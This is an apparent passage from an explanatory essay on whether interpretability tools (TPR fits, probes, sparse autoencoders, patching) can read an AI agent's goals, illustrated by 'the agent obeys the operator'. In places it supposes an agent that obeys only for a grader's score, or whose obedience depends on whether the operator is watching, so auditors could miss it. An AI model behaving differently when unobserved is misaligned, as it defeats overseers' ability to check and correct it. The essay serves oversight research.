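The good results depended on a penalty that discourages DISCOVER from using more dimensions than it needs. The researchers chose the penalty's strength using a separate set of left-out pairs. In those tuning runs, with five new pairs, the fits to three language models scored 86–90% with the penalty and 0% without it. The penalty can't create shared parts that a network lacks, because then the predictions would not match the left-out vectors. But the drop to 0% without the penalty does mean that many decompositions fit the vectors DISCOVER has seen, and that a close fit alone doesn't identify the one that extends to new cases.

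An auditor would face a harder test. Every noun that the researchers kept out of one role still appeared in others, so DISCOVER could learn its vector. An auditor who learned the roles from examples about clerks and managers might have to read a goal about parties that appeared nowhere in the fitting data.

Dawlah and colleagues tried something like this with their linear classifier, training it on some pairs of nouns and testing it on another. At the end of the sentence its accuracy fell to 28%, well below the 50% expected from guessing. They blame the set-up of the test, because the same thing happened with every part of the activation vector they tried. The algebra of TPRs supports them. The vectors of two role-swapped goals differ by

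$$(\text{agent} - \text{operator}) \otimes (\text{obeyer} - \text{obeyed})$$

before any transformation by $W$, and for a clerk and a manager the first factor would be *clerk* − *manager*. The direction that separates the two goals depends on the nouns, so a classifier with fixed weights can fail on new ones even if the network's roles are perfectly reusable. Unbinding each role and comparing the result with known nouns would avoid the problem, though only for nouns whose vectors the auditor already has.

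### Support from other work

No independent group appears to have repeated the DISCOVER experiments or published a criticism of them. The closest thing to a replication is by Zhang and McCoy, and McCoy also co-wrote the DISCOVER paper. They fitted the same kind of equation to six models' vectors for sentences such as "the actor will see the chef". Three were language models and three were embedding models, which produce a single vector for a whole text. The fits accounted for over 90% of the variation in the embedding models' vectors and over 60% in the language models' vectors for the period.

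The lower figure allows for a good deal that the equation doesn't describe. Some of it may not affect the model's behaviour, but it is hard to tell what the rest could be from a sentence with only a subject, a verb and an object.

Zhang and McCoy also compared edits made with the equation to activation patching, a standard technique that copies an activation vector from a run on one sentence into a run on another. In three language models, the two methods had nearly identical effects at every layer and token position, with correlations above 0.999. So the equation captures most of the change in activations when a sentence has a different subject, even if it leaves out much of what the activations share.

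### What the fits leave open

The experimenters supplied the roles in all of these tests. For GPT-OSS-20b, they wrote a separate program for each task that labelled every token using their own knowledge of arithmetic, logic, code or grammar. An auditor looking for an unexpected goal would have no such labels. In 2020, Soulos and colleagues had DISCOVER learn the roles instead, and McCoy and colleagues think broader use will probably require something similar.

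A successful fit can also contain more structure than the network does. If a network distinguishes positions only from left to right, bidirectional roles will still fit it perfectly, because all roles with the same left-to-right position can be given the same vector. In the running example, a scheme with separate roles for obeying willingly and obeying under protest would fit a network that had only one obeyer role, and the auditor could report a distinction that the network doesn't make. One remedy is to remove roles until accuracy drops, but the researchers didn't do this because they wanted to know whether networks use TPRs at all, rather than exactly which ones.

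The inputs were also unusually tidy because they came from templates, and a short conventional program could have solved any of the tasks perfectly. Every structure the researchers read or edited was in the prompt, so none of the tests involved a goal the model had independently of it. The method needs access to a model's internal vectors, so the researchers could use only models with public weights, the largest of which had 27 billion parameters. They ran the full set of tests on only one model, which took over 3,000 hours of computing on advanced chips.

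The fits also don't explain how a network produces such vectors. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang et al.) describes attention heads that could be part of the process. Heads in early layers turn tokens into abstract variables based on how the tokens relate to each other, heads in the middle layers continue a pattern over those variables, and later heads look up the value of the variable that comes next. This mechanism explains how a model might complete an abstract pattern, but not how it comes to have vectors that look like TPRs.

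### Which premises the results affect

The results bear on Fodor and Pylyshyn's 1988 claim that a network's state for *aRb* need not share any meaningful part with its state for *bRa*. This is still true of networks in general, as the network with random vectors for each pair shows. But it poorly describes most of the trained networks in this study, where the same filler and role vectors also work for combinations left out of the fit. Experiments on networks can't confirm or refute the first premise of Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument, that human thought is systematic.

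Chalmers said connectionists still needed to show that training reliably leads to a systematic code. The letter experiments come closest to showing this, since they cover four network designs and ten random starting points for each task. But they don't explain why training favours such codes, which is what Fodor and Pylyshyn asked for.

A defender of the classical view could also argue that language models learn from text written by people, and may have absorbed the structure of minds that were already classical. McCoy and colleagues accept that the structure might depend on training data from symbolic systems. The letter networks are a partial answer to this objection because their lists were random, but their tasks followed exact rules that the researchers chose.

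According to Griffiths and colleagues, the way people combine ideas has been some of the strongest evidence that the mind is a symbolic system, but the abilities of modern networks weaken that inference. The DISCOVER results complicate this argument. If networks combine ideas well because they have developed symbol-like parts, then the ability is still evidence for such parts, in people as well as in networks. But it no longer supports the claim that a system must have them built in from the start. McCoy and colleagues favour Smolensky's view that networks only approximate symbols.

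Fodor and McLaughlin argued in 1990 that once terms are summed, they are no longer there to cause anything. This claim is harder to test. Changing one term in a fitted code while holding the others fixed changes behaviour in the way expected from that term. But the code is still a sum, so these edits do not refute the claim that the terms are absent. Fodor and McLaughlin could reply that only the total acts on the next layer, both before and after the edit, and no experiment of this kind could prove them wrong.

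DISCOVER describes the vectors that the later layers of GPT-OSS-20b receive, but nobody has yet traced what those layers do with them. Classicists would have a stronger case if the layers unbound the fillers and worked on them one at a time, as a classical system would. If the layers responded to the whole vector instead, GPT-OSS-20b would resemble the much smaller network that Chalmers trained to turn active sentences into passive ones.

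## Context-dependent blends and approximate symbols

When researchers fit a tensor product representation (TPR) to a network's vectors, they assume that each word contributes the same filler vector to every sentence it appears in. If a word's vector changes with its context, the network can represent a sentence well in a vector that is still hard to translate part by part.

### Coffee in the context of a cup

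In a debate in 1984, Pylyshyn suggested a way to find the part of a network's state that stands for coffee. Take the representation of a cup with coffee and subtract the representation of a cup without coffee. In *On the Proper Treatment of Connectionism*, Smolensky (1988) carried out the subtraction for an imaginary network whose units stand for simple features:

| Feature | Cup with coffee | Cup without coffee | Difference |
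|---|---|---|---|
| Upright container with a handle | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Hot liquid | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Burnt odour | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Brown liquid with a flat top | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Brown liquid with curved sides and bottom | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Brown liquid touching porcelain | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The features in the last column represent coffee, but only as it is in a cup. Starting from a can with coffee would leave a different set of features, and starting from a tree with coffee would presumably leave no liquid at all. These patterns have a family resemblance, and their shared features let the network treat coffee similarly in different places, but none of them is *the* symbol for coffee. Smolensky also noted that "brown liquid touching porcelain" belongs to neither the coffee nor the cup alone, so even this one state can be only roughly divided into parts. The context is part of the network's symbol for coffee,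 whereas in a symbolic system it consists of the other symbols around it.

An exact TPR does not allow this. It requires that

$$v(\text{cup with coffee}) - v(\text{cup without coffee}) = v(\text{can with coffee}) - v(\text{can without coffee})$$

because each side equals coffee bound to its role. In the imaginary network the left side includes contact with porcelain and the right side doesn't. The same comparison works for the running example. Suppose that making the agent the obeyed party, in place of the manager, changes the vector by one amount when a clerk is obeying and by another when the operator is. Then no single vector stands for the agent as the obeyed party.

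The example shows that a network could work this way, but not that trained networks do. Smolensky chose the features himself and called them crude. If one unit for brown liquid and another for porcelain replaced the unit for "brown liquid touching porcelain", the representation of coffee would be much the same for a cup as for a can. GPT-OSS-20b also answered almost as well from fitted TPRs, which leave out such interactions between words. But context had little chance to matter in its tasks, since making "The spy helped the poet" passive doesn't require knowing how spies help people.

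### Sixteen beliefs in 73 numbers

A more radical argument concerns whole beliefs rather than single concepts. In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) start from the ordinary view that beliefs and desires are states that have meanings, cause behaviour, and can each appear, disappear or take effect separately. They call this *propositional modularity*. For example, Henry can forget that the car keys are in the refrigerator and forget nothing else. Alice wants to send some e-mail and also wants to see her research assistant. Either desire could take her to the office, and people assume there is a fact about which one did.

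Ramsey and colleagues then trained a small network, Network A, to judge 16 statements, such as "Dogs have fur" (true) and "Fish have legs" (false). It had 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit, for a total of 73 weights and constants. Training continued until the output was above 0.9 for every true statement and below 0.1 for every false one. Each weight affected the answers to many statements, so they thought it made no sense to ask whether the stored belief that dogs have fur had played a part in a particular answer.

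Network B learned the same 16 statements as Network A, plus "Fish have eggs". Its weights differed from Network A's in many places, but no separable part of the difference corresponded to the extra belief. Both networks stored the information that dogs have fur, but Ramsey and colleagues argued that their units and weights shared no feature that could be identified as that belief in a scientific law.

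They concluded that if human memory works like these networks, then beliefs and desires do not exist, just like phlogiston, the substance chemists once thought burning things released. They offered no view on whether human memory does work this way.

The same question arises for an AI agent that carries out an order. It may want to obey the operator or to get a high score from whoever is grading it. An auditor needs to know which desire produced the action, because the two would lead to different behaviour when nobody is grading. If the agent stores its desires the way Network A stores its beliefs, the question may have no answer.

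The widespread differences between the two networks are weak evidence of where the seventeenth belief is. Training usually starts from random weights, and two networks that learned the *same* 16 statements from different starting points would also differ almost everywhere.

Ramsey and colleagues also considered the reply that each belief might have its own code that nobody had found yet. For example, a word processor can scatter a sentence over many memory addresses, but someone who knows the system can still delete that sentence alone. Ramsey and colleagues conceded that finding such a code in their networks would seriously undermine their argument, but said critics had to show that it was likely, not just possible.

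Network A does have hidden parts of one kind. The subject of each statement arrives on eight input units and the predicate on the other eight. Each hidden unit adds up its weighted inputs before applying its non-linear function, so its total is a contribution from the subject, plus one from the predicate, plus a constant. If $t$ stands for the list of all four totals, then

$$t(\text{cats have legs}) = t(\text{cats have fur}) + t(\text{dogs have legs}) - t(\text{dogs have fur})$$

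This must be true for any weights, though nobody would notice it by looking at the 73 numbers. It may also help explain why the network correctly accepted "Cats have legs", which was not in its training set.

However, these parts stand for dogs and for fur, not for the belief that dogs have fur. "Dogs have fins" also has a subject part and a predicate part, but the network rejects it. All the weights together determine which combinations the network accepts. The DISCOVER fits have the same limitation. They show that vectors can have parts that are invisible in the raw numbers, but these are parts of a sentence the model is currently processing. No one has shown that the weights store each belief or goal separately.

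A belief might instead be a pattern of activation. "Dogs have fur" produced the pattern (21, 75, 73, 12) in the four hidden units, and each statement had its own pattern. Ramsey and colleagues answered that such a pattern lasts only while the network is processing the statement, whereas people believe for years that kangaroos are marsupials without thinking about it. A disposition to produce the pattern does last, but all the dispositions depend on the same weights, so it is hard to see how one could be active while another was not. This is a good argument about dormant goals, but it has less force against active goals, which can be patterns in the activations when they influence behaviour.

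### Eliminativism, implementationalism and limitivism

Ramsey and colleagues use "eliminativism" for the view that beliefs and desires do not exist. In the debate over neural networks, the word more often refers to a view about symbols. Smolensky defined this view and its rivals by comparing a system's lower-level description, in terms of units and weights, with its higher-level description, in terms of symbols and rules.

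| Position | How the two descriptions are related | What the symbolic description is worth |
|---|---|---|
| Implementationalism | The system's higher-level states change exactly as the symbolic description specifies | It is complete and precise at its own level |
| Eliminativism | There is no systematic relation, and any resemblance is accidental | It explains nothing about the system |
| Limitivism | The symbolic description is approximately true in certain circumstances, and the lower level explains why | It gives good explanations in those circumstances and may fail elsewhere |

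Implementation here has the same meaning as in computing, where a Lisp program describes exactly what any machine that correctly runs Lisp will do with it. Smolensky compared limitivism to the relation between quantum theory and Newton's mechanics. Newton's laws are strictly false, but quantum theory explains why they work so well for large, slow objects. In the same way, a network should come closer to a symbol system as some quantity approaches a limit. For example, the number of units might grow without bound, or the overlap between stored vectors might shrink to zero, which would remove crosstalk.

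Smolensky and Riley built a network that answered questions about a simple electrical circuit, such as what happens to the voltages when one resistance goes up. Given a well-posed question and unlimited time, it always obeyed Ohm's law, even though it contained no explicit rule for the law, only many weak constraints that could each be overridden by the others. When a question contained contradictory information, the network satisfied as many of the circuit's laws as it could and broke the rest. Someone who had seen it answer only well-posed questions would have predicted these other answers badly. An AI system could likewise behave exactly as if it had the goal of obeying its operator until it received conflicting orders.

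Commenting on Smolensky's article, the philosophers Andrew Woodfield and Adam Morton objected that a real symbolic system can perform imperfectly. People usually fall short of ideals, and an adding machine with a worn gear is still an adding machine. This seems right, so we cannot decide between implementationalism and limitivism from an error rate alone. Random slips would suggest a symbol system with faults, whereas limitivism predicts that the symbolic description will fail specifically in circumstances that the units and weights explain.

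Griffiths and colleagues think today's networks probably fall somewhere between the two extremes. They add that settling this will take philosophical work as well as experiments, because researchers have to decide when one kind of system counts as implementing another.

### A decoder that does better on idealised vectors

The most direct evidence offered for limitivism comes from the vectors that GPT-OSS-20b computes at the period of a sentence. McCoy and colleagues trained a decoder to reconstruct sentences from these vectors. On complex sentences such as "The polite runner avoided the magician after the sailor hired the photographer", the decoder got every word right 71% of the time at the model's middle layer. Its accuracy rose to 96% when it was given vectors computed from the fitted TPR, with word positions as roles, although it had never seen such vectors in training. They found that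 TPR vectors also improved accuracy for other language models, often by a large margin.

McCoy and colleagues conclude that the model's own vectors follow a TPR only approximately. The decoder learned to rely on the TPR pattern, so it does better when the pattern is exact. They also argue that edits to a true symbol system would always work, whereas about one in ten of their edits to GPT-OSS-20b failed. But the edits came from a fitted equation, so some of the failures may come from errors in the fit.

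The 71% and the 96% could also have other explanations. The fitted vectors contain information that the real ones may lack, because the equation starts from the correct words and their positions. If GPT-OSS-20b had not recorded the photographer at the period at all, the fitted vector would still include the photographer. Some of the gap could therefore come from words the model left out rather than words it stored imprecisely.

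The fitting method may also remove more than noise. It minimises the squared error, so it keeps what sentences with the same word in the same position have in common and averages out the rest, which might include how plausible the sentence is or the model's predictions about what comes next. This information would interfere with a decoder whose only task is to name the words, but the model might depend on it. An implementationalist could accept both numbers and say that the vector contains an exact TPR with other information added to it.

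The 71% figure also depends partly on the decoder, which had six layers. A larger decoder, or one with more training, might recover more from the same vectors.

The model's performance on syllogisms gives some reason to doubt that imprecise symbols limited its accuracy. It got about a quarter of them wrong, yet its accuracy barely changed when it worked from fitted vectors. If imprecise input vectors had caused many of its mistakes, exact ones should have helped. The syllogism test is not strictly comparable to the other test, though, because it replaced the vectors at every token of the problem, while the other used only the period.

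So the result is consistent with limitivism but doesn't favor it over other views. It also cannot show that networks approach a limit, since that would require a series of networks in which the gap shrank as size, training or precision increased. McCoy and colleagues take no position on which of these limits is relevant.

### Goals with mixed fillers

If symbols in networks are only approximate, a role might hold a weighted mix of fillers, or a filler might occupy a weighted mix of roles. The mathematics of TPRs allows such mixtures, and McCoy and colleagues call systems that have them *gradient symbol systems*. They have not yet looked for these mixtures with DISCOVER, but suggest that doing so could help explain how language models handle natural language.

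In the running example, *agent* is (1, 2), *operator* is (3, 1), the obeyer role is (1, 0) and the obeyed role is (1, 1). Suppose the agent is the obeyer, and the obeyed role holds three quarters of *operator* and one quarter of *agent*:

$$0.75\begin{pmatrix}3\\1\end{pmatrix}+0.25\begin{pmatrix}1\\2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2.5\\1.25\end{pmatrix}$$

The whole goal is then

$$\begin{pmatrix}1\\2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}2.5\\1.25\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}3.5&2.5\\3.25&1.25\end{pmatrix}$$

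Unbinding the obeyed role returns (2.5, 1.25), which has a cosine similarity of 0.99 to *operator* and 0.80 to *agent*. If the auditor's method picks the nearest known party, the auditor will report that the agent obeys the operator and miss the quarter of the blend that comes from *agent*.

An auditor who noticed the mixture would still have trouble interpreting it. The network might be unsure who its operator is, it might give the operator's orders three times the weight of its own preferences, or it might follow its own preferences only when little is at stake. The matrix also equals three quarters of the matrix for "the agent obeys the operator" plus one quarter of the matrix for "the agent obeys itself", so the auditor cannot tell from the matrix alone whether the network has one goal with a mixed filler or two goals of different strengths. To distinguish them, the auditor would have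 to examine how later layers use the matrix.

In the worst case, the mixture is an equal blend of the two role-swapped goals:

$$\frac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix}4&3\\3&1\end{pmatrix}+\frac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix}4&1\\3&2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}4&2\\3&1.5\end{pmatrix}$$

Unbinding either role now gives (2, 1.5), which is half *agent* and half *operator*. Even an auditor who did everything correctly couldn't tell who obeys whom, because the vector doesn't contain that information.

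### How small errors add up

Mistakes in reading single parts accumulate in longer goals. Take "the agent obeys the operator unless the regulator objects to the plan". A reader has to identify the obeyer, the obeyed party, the objector, the thing objected to, and which clause is the exception. If the reader gets each of these five bindings right with probability 0.97, independently of the others, the chance of getting the whole goal right is

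$$0.97^5 \approx 0.86$$

Here is how the figure changes with the number of bindings and the accuracy of each:

| Bindings in the goal | 90% accuracy on each | 97% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81% | 94% | 98% |
| 5 | 59% | 86% | 95% |
| 10 | 35% | 74% | 90% |
| 20 | 12% | 54% | 82% |

To read 99% of five-part goals correctly, the reader would need to be right about each part 99.8% of the time.

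Independence is a pessimistic assumption. If each of five bindings is read correctly 97% of the time, the share of goals read correctly could be anywhere from 85%, if no goal ever contained two errors, to 97%, if the errors always fell in the same goals. Errors probably cluster, since a sentence in which the reader gets one role wrong is likely to cause errors in others. Clustering would raise the share of goals read correctly, but it would also concentrate the errors in unusual goals, which an auditor has most reason to worry about.

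### Whether the remainder is noise or content

A fitted TPR always leaves part of the network's actual vector unexplained. McCoy and colleagues say this remainder could be just noise, but they see important reasons to think it gives networks abilities that purely symbolic systems lack. Much of natural language depends on shades of meaning and statistical tendencies that rules capture poorly, and networks handle it better than any known symbolic program.

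For grammar, it may not matter much whether the remainder is noise or content. If the remainder at a period encodes that the sentence sounds odd, a reader who ignores it can still recover every word in the right order, and researchers can check the result against the original sentence. A goal that a network formed in training has no original sentence to check against, and a reading can get every word of the goal right and still mislead. Suppose a network's vector for *obeys* differs slightly depending on whether the operator is watching, as the pattern for coffee differed between a cup and a can. A reader who matched both versions to the same word would report that the agent obeys the operator and miss the most important condition, whether the operator is watching. A high average score over ordinary cases would not reveal the omission, because the condition might affect behaviour only rarely.

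Researchers can test whether the remainder matters by removing it and seeing what changes. The experiments that ran GPT-OSS-20b on fitted vectors effectively did this, but on tasks that required only the symbols. A more relevant test would put an AI agent in situations where the operator's orders conflict with something else the agent has been trained to pursue. Researchers would run the agent once on its own vectors and once on fitted ones. If it obeyed in one run and not in the other, the remainder must have contained part of its goal.

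## What probes and feature dictionaries recover from role-filler vectors

Most researchers inspect language models with general tools that don't depend on assumptions about roles, and few fit a tensor product representation (TPR). A linear probe predicts a label, such as which noun is the subject, from a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation vector. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to rebuild activation vectors from a dictionary of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Activation patching copies an activation vector from one run of the model into another.

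Zhang and McCoy worked out what each of the three tools would return if a network's vectors were tensor product representations (TPRs). They then built each tool from fitted fillers and roles and compared it with a version made in the usual way.

### Probes as unbinding

Suppose that an activation vector is $h = W\,\mathrm{vec}(E) + b$, where $E$ is the grid of summed products. A probe for role $j$ can undo $W$ and $b$ to recover the grid, unbind the role, and compare the result with a vocabulary of known fillers:

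$$\mathrm{vec}(\hat E) = W^{+}(h-b), \qquad \hat f_j = \hat E\,u_j, \qquad \text{scores} = F\hat f_j$$

Here $W^{+}$ is an approximate inverse of $W$, $u_j$ is the unbinding vector for the role, and each row of $F$ is a known filler, scaled to length 1. Every step is a weighted sum plus a constant, so the three steps combine into one such sum for each filler, which is what a linear probe computes.

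In the running example, unbinding the obeyer from "the agent obeys the operator" gives (1, 2), which has a cosine similarity of 1 to *agent* and 0.71 to *operator*. Unbinding it from "the operator obeys the agent" gives (3, 1), which has a similarity of 1 to *operator* and 0.71 to *agent*.

The experiments used the six models that the researchers had already fitted with the TPR equation: three embedding models (ModernBERT, EmbeddingGemma and Qwen3-Embedding-8B) and three language models (Qwen3-8B, OLMo-2-13B and GPT-OSS-20B). The 29,645 sentences, such as "the linguist will help the chef", combined 77 occupations and five verbs. On EmbeddingGemma and Qwen3-8B, probes built from the equation named the subject, verb and object correctly at least 98% of the time, within two percentage points of probes trained on labelled sentences. The gap was larger for subjects on ModernBERT, where the probe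 built from the equation was correct 90% of the time and the trained probe 99%.

Both kinds of probe can miss information that a network uses. Zhang and McCoy also tested small recurrent networks that reverse lists of six numbers. In one network, the trained probe identified the first number only 59% of the time and the constructed probe 57%, yet the network's output half, which isn't limited to one weighted sum, reversed every test list correctly from the same vector. An auditor whose linear probe couldn't find the obeyer therefore shouldn't conclude that the network had lost that information.

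The constructed probes for subject and object use the same filler vectors, and Zhang and McCoy suggest that trained probes may also use shared fillers. The constructed probes' success is weak evidence for this, because $W$ could again have acted as a lookup table. For the language models, $W$ had 1,024 inputs, and the sentences contain only 159 different noun-role and verb-role pairs.

In a more convincing test, they refitted the equation on sentences in which seven nouns never appeared as subjects and seven others never appeared as objects. The equation still accounted for 95% of the variation on sentences with the missing combinations, compared with 97% on familiar ones. This test covered only the embedding models, but the left-out-pair tests by McCoy and colleagues suggest the same for language models.

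### Dictionary features as role-filler pairs

Sparse autoencoders are a form of dictionary learning, a method that assumes each activation vector combines a few vectors from a larger unknown set and tries to find that set (*Scaling Monosemanticity*, 2026). A TPR is a sum of a few role-filler pairs, so a dictionary fitted to TPRs would naturally list the pairs. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024) considered a simpler code, which adds one item's vector to a transformed copy of another's. They similarly expected dictionary learning to return a separate "echo" of each concept for each position.

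The feature for filler $f$ in role $j$ follows from the same steps as the probe. It unbinds the role, takes the dot product of the result with $f$, and replaces any negative score with zero. Take the four-number vectors from the earlier example, (4, 2, 6, 2) for "the agent obeys the operator" and (8, −1, 5, 0) for "the operator obeys the agent". Two features for the agent are

$$\text{agent-as-obeyer} = -0.18h_1 - 0.08h_2 + 0.16h_3 + 0.18h_4 + 0.56$$

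$$\text{agent-as-obeyed} = 0.23h_1 - 0.02h_2 - 0.16h_3 + 0.07h_4 - 0.06$$

The first gives 1 for the first goal and 0 for the second, and the other gives 0 and 1. (Both features test for the agent with the vector (−0.2, 0.6), which ignores the operator. The agent's own vector would not work here, because its dot product is 5 with *agent* and also 5 with *operator*.)

Zhang and McCoy compared three kinds of autoencoder. One learned its features without labels, one learned them with a label for each of the 159 pairs, and one came directly from the fitted equation. They scored each feature by how often it was more active on a sentence containing its pair than on one without it, so guessing would score 50%.

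| Model | Learned without labels | Learned with labels | Built from the equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT | 72.5% | 100.0% | 99.8% |
| EmbeddingGemma | 92.6% | 97.3% | 100.0% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 80.8% | 99.4% | 99.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 94.1% | 99.8% | 94.9% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 94.0% | 99.9% | 99.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 97.9% | 99.5% | 99.9% |

The high scores in the last column show that a dictionary of pairs can come from a TPR, but not that an ordinary autoencoder finds one by itself. The autoencoders without labels had between 1,024 and 4,096 features for 159 pairs. Each sentence contained only three pairs, but for OLMo-2 and GPT-OSS-20B the autoencoder was set to use about 128 features at once. The researchers also named each unlabelled feature after the pair it matched best, then averaged the scores over features. A pair with no feature of its own would therefore not have lowered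 the average, though an auditor would want to know about it.

Even an accurately labeled feature can encode information that its label leaves out. The autoencoders built from the equation recovered 98–99% of the variation in the language models' vectors, compared with 64–74% for the equation itself. Part of the difference may come from how the researchers calculated the two scores. But the equation can only mark a role-filler pair as present or absent, whereas an autoencoder gives each feature a strength, which can vary with details not covered by a label like "chef as subject".

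### The cost of a flat list

The 159 pair features consist of 77 subjects, 77 objects and five verbs. A TPR for the same sentences needs 82 filler vectors and three role vectors, 85 in all. The saving is modest because the sentences are so simple, but it grows with the number of fillers and roles. With 10,000 fillers and 50 roles, the counts would be 500,000 and 10,050. (The TPR also needs the matrix $W$, but nobody has to find a meaning for each entry of $W$.)

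A longer list also needs more data. Wattenberg and Viégas point out that "inspiring" and "architecture" might each be common enough for an algorithm to find, while the combination is too rare. The same could happen to *operator-as-obeyer*. Ordinary text often describes software obeying people but rarely the reverse, so the dictionary might lack the feature an auditor most needs.

A flat list also hides that *agent-as-obeyer* and *agent-as-obeyed* share a part, the agent. In the example, the weights of these two features are (−0.18, −0.08, 0.16, 0.18) and (0.23, −0.02, −0.16, 0.07). Their cosine similarity is −0.59, so an auditor comparing them would have no reason to suspect the connection, and after labelling one would have to label the other from scratch.

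A flat list also makes editing harder. Wattenberg and Viégas imagine a model in which each token's vector contains one vector for toxic content in the current word and a transformed copy of that vector for toxic content in the previous word. A probe could predict toxic output well from the copy alone, but subtracting only the copy might do little to prevent toxic output. They call this a predict/control discrepancy. Similarly, an auditor who deleted *agent-as-obeyer* could leave *agent-as-obeyed* untouched.

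Such families of features may appear in practice. In a dictionary that Bricken and colleagues extracted from a language model in 2023, Wattenberg and Viégas found one feature for prepositions in scientific contexts and another for prepositions in discussions of poetry, but no general feature for English prepositions. They stress that their explanation is conjectural, and context could split a feature for other reasons.

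They suggest looking for a single linear transformation that turns many features into their echoes. If it took *clerk-as-obeyer* to *clerk-as-obeyed*, and did the same for every other party, the shared parts would be visible again. The transformation would have to work on parties left out of the fitting, because when vectors have thousands of numbers, a linear transformation can match a few dozen arbitrary pairs perfectly. A more direct approach is to build the probe around roles and fillers from the start. McCoy and colleagues report that Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg did this in 2026.

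### Patching as an exchange of pairs

For activation patching, Zhang and McCoy used prompts such as "the linguist will see the student. the student will be seen by the", which a model should complete with "linguist". A second prompt had an actor in place of the linguist. If the vectors are TPRs, then those from the two prompts differ by

$$W\,\mathrm{vec}\big((f_{\text{linguist}} - f_{\text{actor}}) \otimes r_{\text{subject}}\big)$$

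and a researcher can calculate the replacement without the second run. This is why the calculated patches could match the copied ones almost perfectly. With both methods, the effective place to patch moved from the subject in early layers to the last token in late ones.

Each of these patches puts a new party into one role. Turning "the agent obeys the operator" into "the operator obeys the agent" requires changing both role-filler pairs at once, which this experiment did not test. Patching also tests something narrower than the other tools do. If copying a vector from the role-swapped sentence reverses the model's behaviour, the auditor learns that the vector carries the difference between the goals, but must already know what the two sentences mean.

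### The hyperdimensional probe

Bronzini and colleagues trained a network to translate a model's vectors into a vector symbolic architecture (VSA) so they could query the result with the VSA's algebra. Their method, which they called a hyperdimensional probe, doesn't assume that the model's vectors already have role-filler structure.

Their main test used analogies such as "Denmark is to krone as Mexico is to", where the answer is "peso". The probe works as follows:

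1. Take the model's vectors at the last token from the second half of its layers, group them into five clusters and add up the cluster averages.
2. Feed the sum to a network with tens of millions of parameters, trained to output a vector of 4,096 entries close to the sign of (Denmark ∘ krone) + (Mexico ∘ peso), where ∘ is entry-by-entry multiplication.
3. Multiply the output by the vector for *Mexico* and find the most similar concept in the vocabulary.

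The analogies in the training text were in a compact form with colons, while the test used the wordier form above. Across six models, from GPT-2 to Llama 4 Scout, the probe's top answer was the correct concept 83% of the time. With shuffled activations on Llama 3.1, it was correct 8% of the time. The models' most likely next token was the right word only 35% of the time.

Bronzini and colleagues take the difference as a sign that models often represent an answer they fail to produce. But the probe may have supplied some of the answers itself. Its training data included the same word pairs, so it could have learned that *Mexico* goes with *peso* in an analogy about currencies. It would then need to detect only the country and the topic. Shuffling the activations also destroys those clues, so the shuffling control cannot separate the two explanations. The researchers changed the wording to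 try to limit this effect, but acknowledge that they could not measure how well it worked. In about 2% of cases, the probe returned a word linked to the right key in a different kind of analogy, which they attribute to memorised associations.

The researchers also tried several concepts for unbinding and kept whichever gave the best match to the words of the analogy, which included the correct answer. An auditor looking for an unknown goal would not have that answer to compare with.

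The results also do not show that language models use a VSA internally, because a sufficiently flexible network can translate many kinds of code into whatever format its trainers choose. The main version of the probe only translates from the model's vectors into the VSA, so it cannot test whether the model uses the concepts the probe finds. In a preliminary experiment, the researchers added a translation back into the model's vectors and used it to switch the language of generated text, with mixed success across language pairs.

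For relational goals, the choice of what to bind matters more. The analogy code multiplies the two words in each pair together, and multiplication gives the same result in either order:

$$\text{agent} \circ \text{operator} = \text{operator} \circ \text{agent}$$

A probe trained on this code would therefore have the same target for both role-swapped goals. Binding each party to a role vector fixes this if the roles are specific enough. One extension the paper suggests would encode "The city of Turin is in Italy" by binding each word to its part of speech. *Turin* and *Italy* are both proper nouns, so "Italy is in Turin" would get the same code apart from the word "city".

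For ordinary questions, unlike analogies, Bronzini and colleagues added up the concepts in each question without binding them to roles. In the probe's output, concepts from the question faded by 8.0% after Llama 3.1 gave a wrong answer, compared with 4.8% across the whole sample. This difference may help diagnose errors, but a sum of concepts cannot record which concept fills which role, such as who obeys whom.

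### What each tool returns for the two goals

If a network stores the running example as a TPR with the roles of obeyer and obeyed, and each tool works as intended, an auditor would get these results:

| Tool | The agent obeys the operator | The operator obeys the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Probe for any mention of the agent | yes | yes |
| Probe for the obeyer | agent | operator |
| Dictionary of pairs | agent-as-obeyer, operator-as-obeyed | operator-as-obeyer, agent-as-obeyed |
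| Patching from the other goal | behaviour changes to the operator obeying | behaviour changes to the agent obeying |
| Hyperdimensional probe, parties bound to each other | agent ∘ operator | agent ∘ operator |
| Hyperdimensional probe, parties bound to roles | agent ∘ obeyer + operator ∘ obeyed | operator ∘ obeyer + agent ∘ obeyed |

The probe for the obeyer gives the shortest answer, but it depends heavily on its training sentences. If the network encodes roles as word positions and every training sentence is active, the probe will learn to pick out the first noun and will misidentify the obeyer in passive sentences.

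Like a clean-up memory, a trained probe will give the wrong label if the obeyer isn't on its list. A feature dictionary without a feature for *regulator-as-obeyer* may show nothing, or activate the feature for a similar party.

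## From readable structure to a reading of the system's goals

Suppose an auditor's tool finds the proposition *the operator obeys the agent* in a model's activations and correctly identifies who obeys whom. The auditor still has to find out whether this is one of the model's goals or just something it represents. Chalmers calls the attempt to recover both the proposition and the attitude toward it *propositional interpretability*. Most current tools recover only concepts.

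### Why the attitude is not another part

A TPR can include a role for the one who wants something, as in "the agent wants the operator to approve the plan". An auditor who unbinds that role learns that the model represents a desire, which is different from having one. The model could compute the same vector whenever it processes text about an agent's wishes, whether or not it shares them.

Chalmers describes two kinds of principle that philosophers use to decide what a state represents. Under *information* principles, what a state represents depends on what causes it, so a unit that fires in response to cats represents cats. *Use* principles are based on the state's effects instead. According to a classic use principle, a system desires an outcome roughly when it acts in ways that would bring about that outcome if its beliefs were true.

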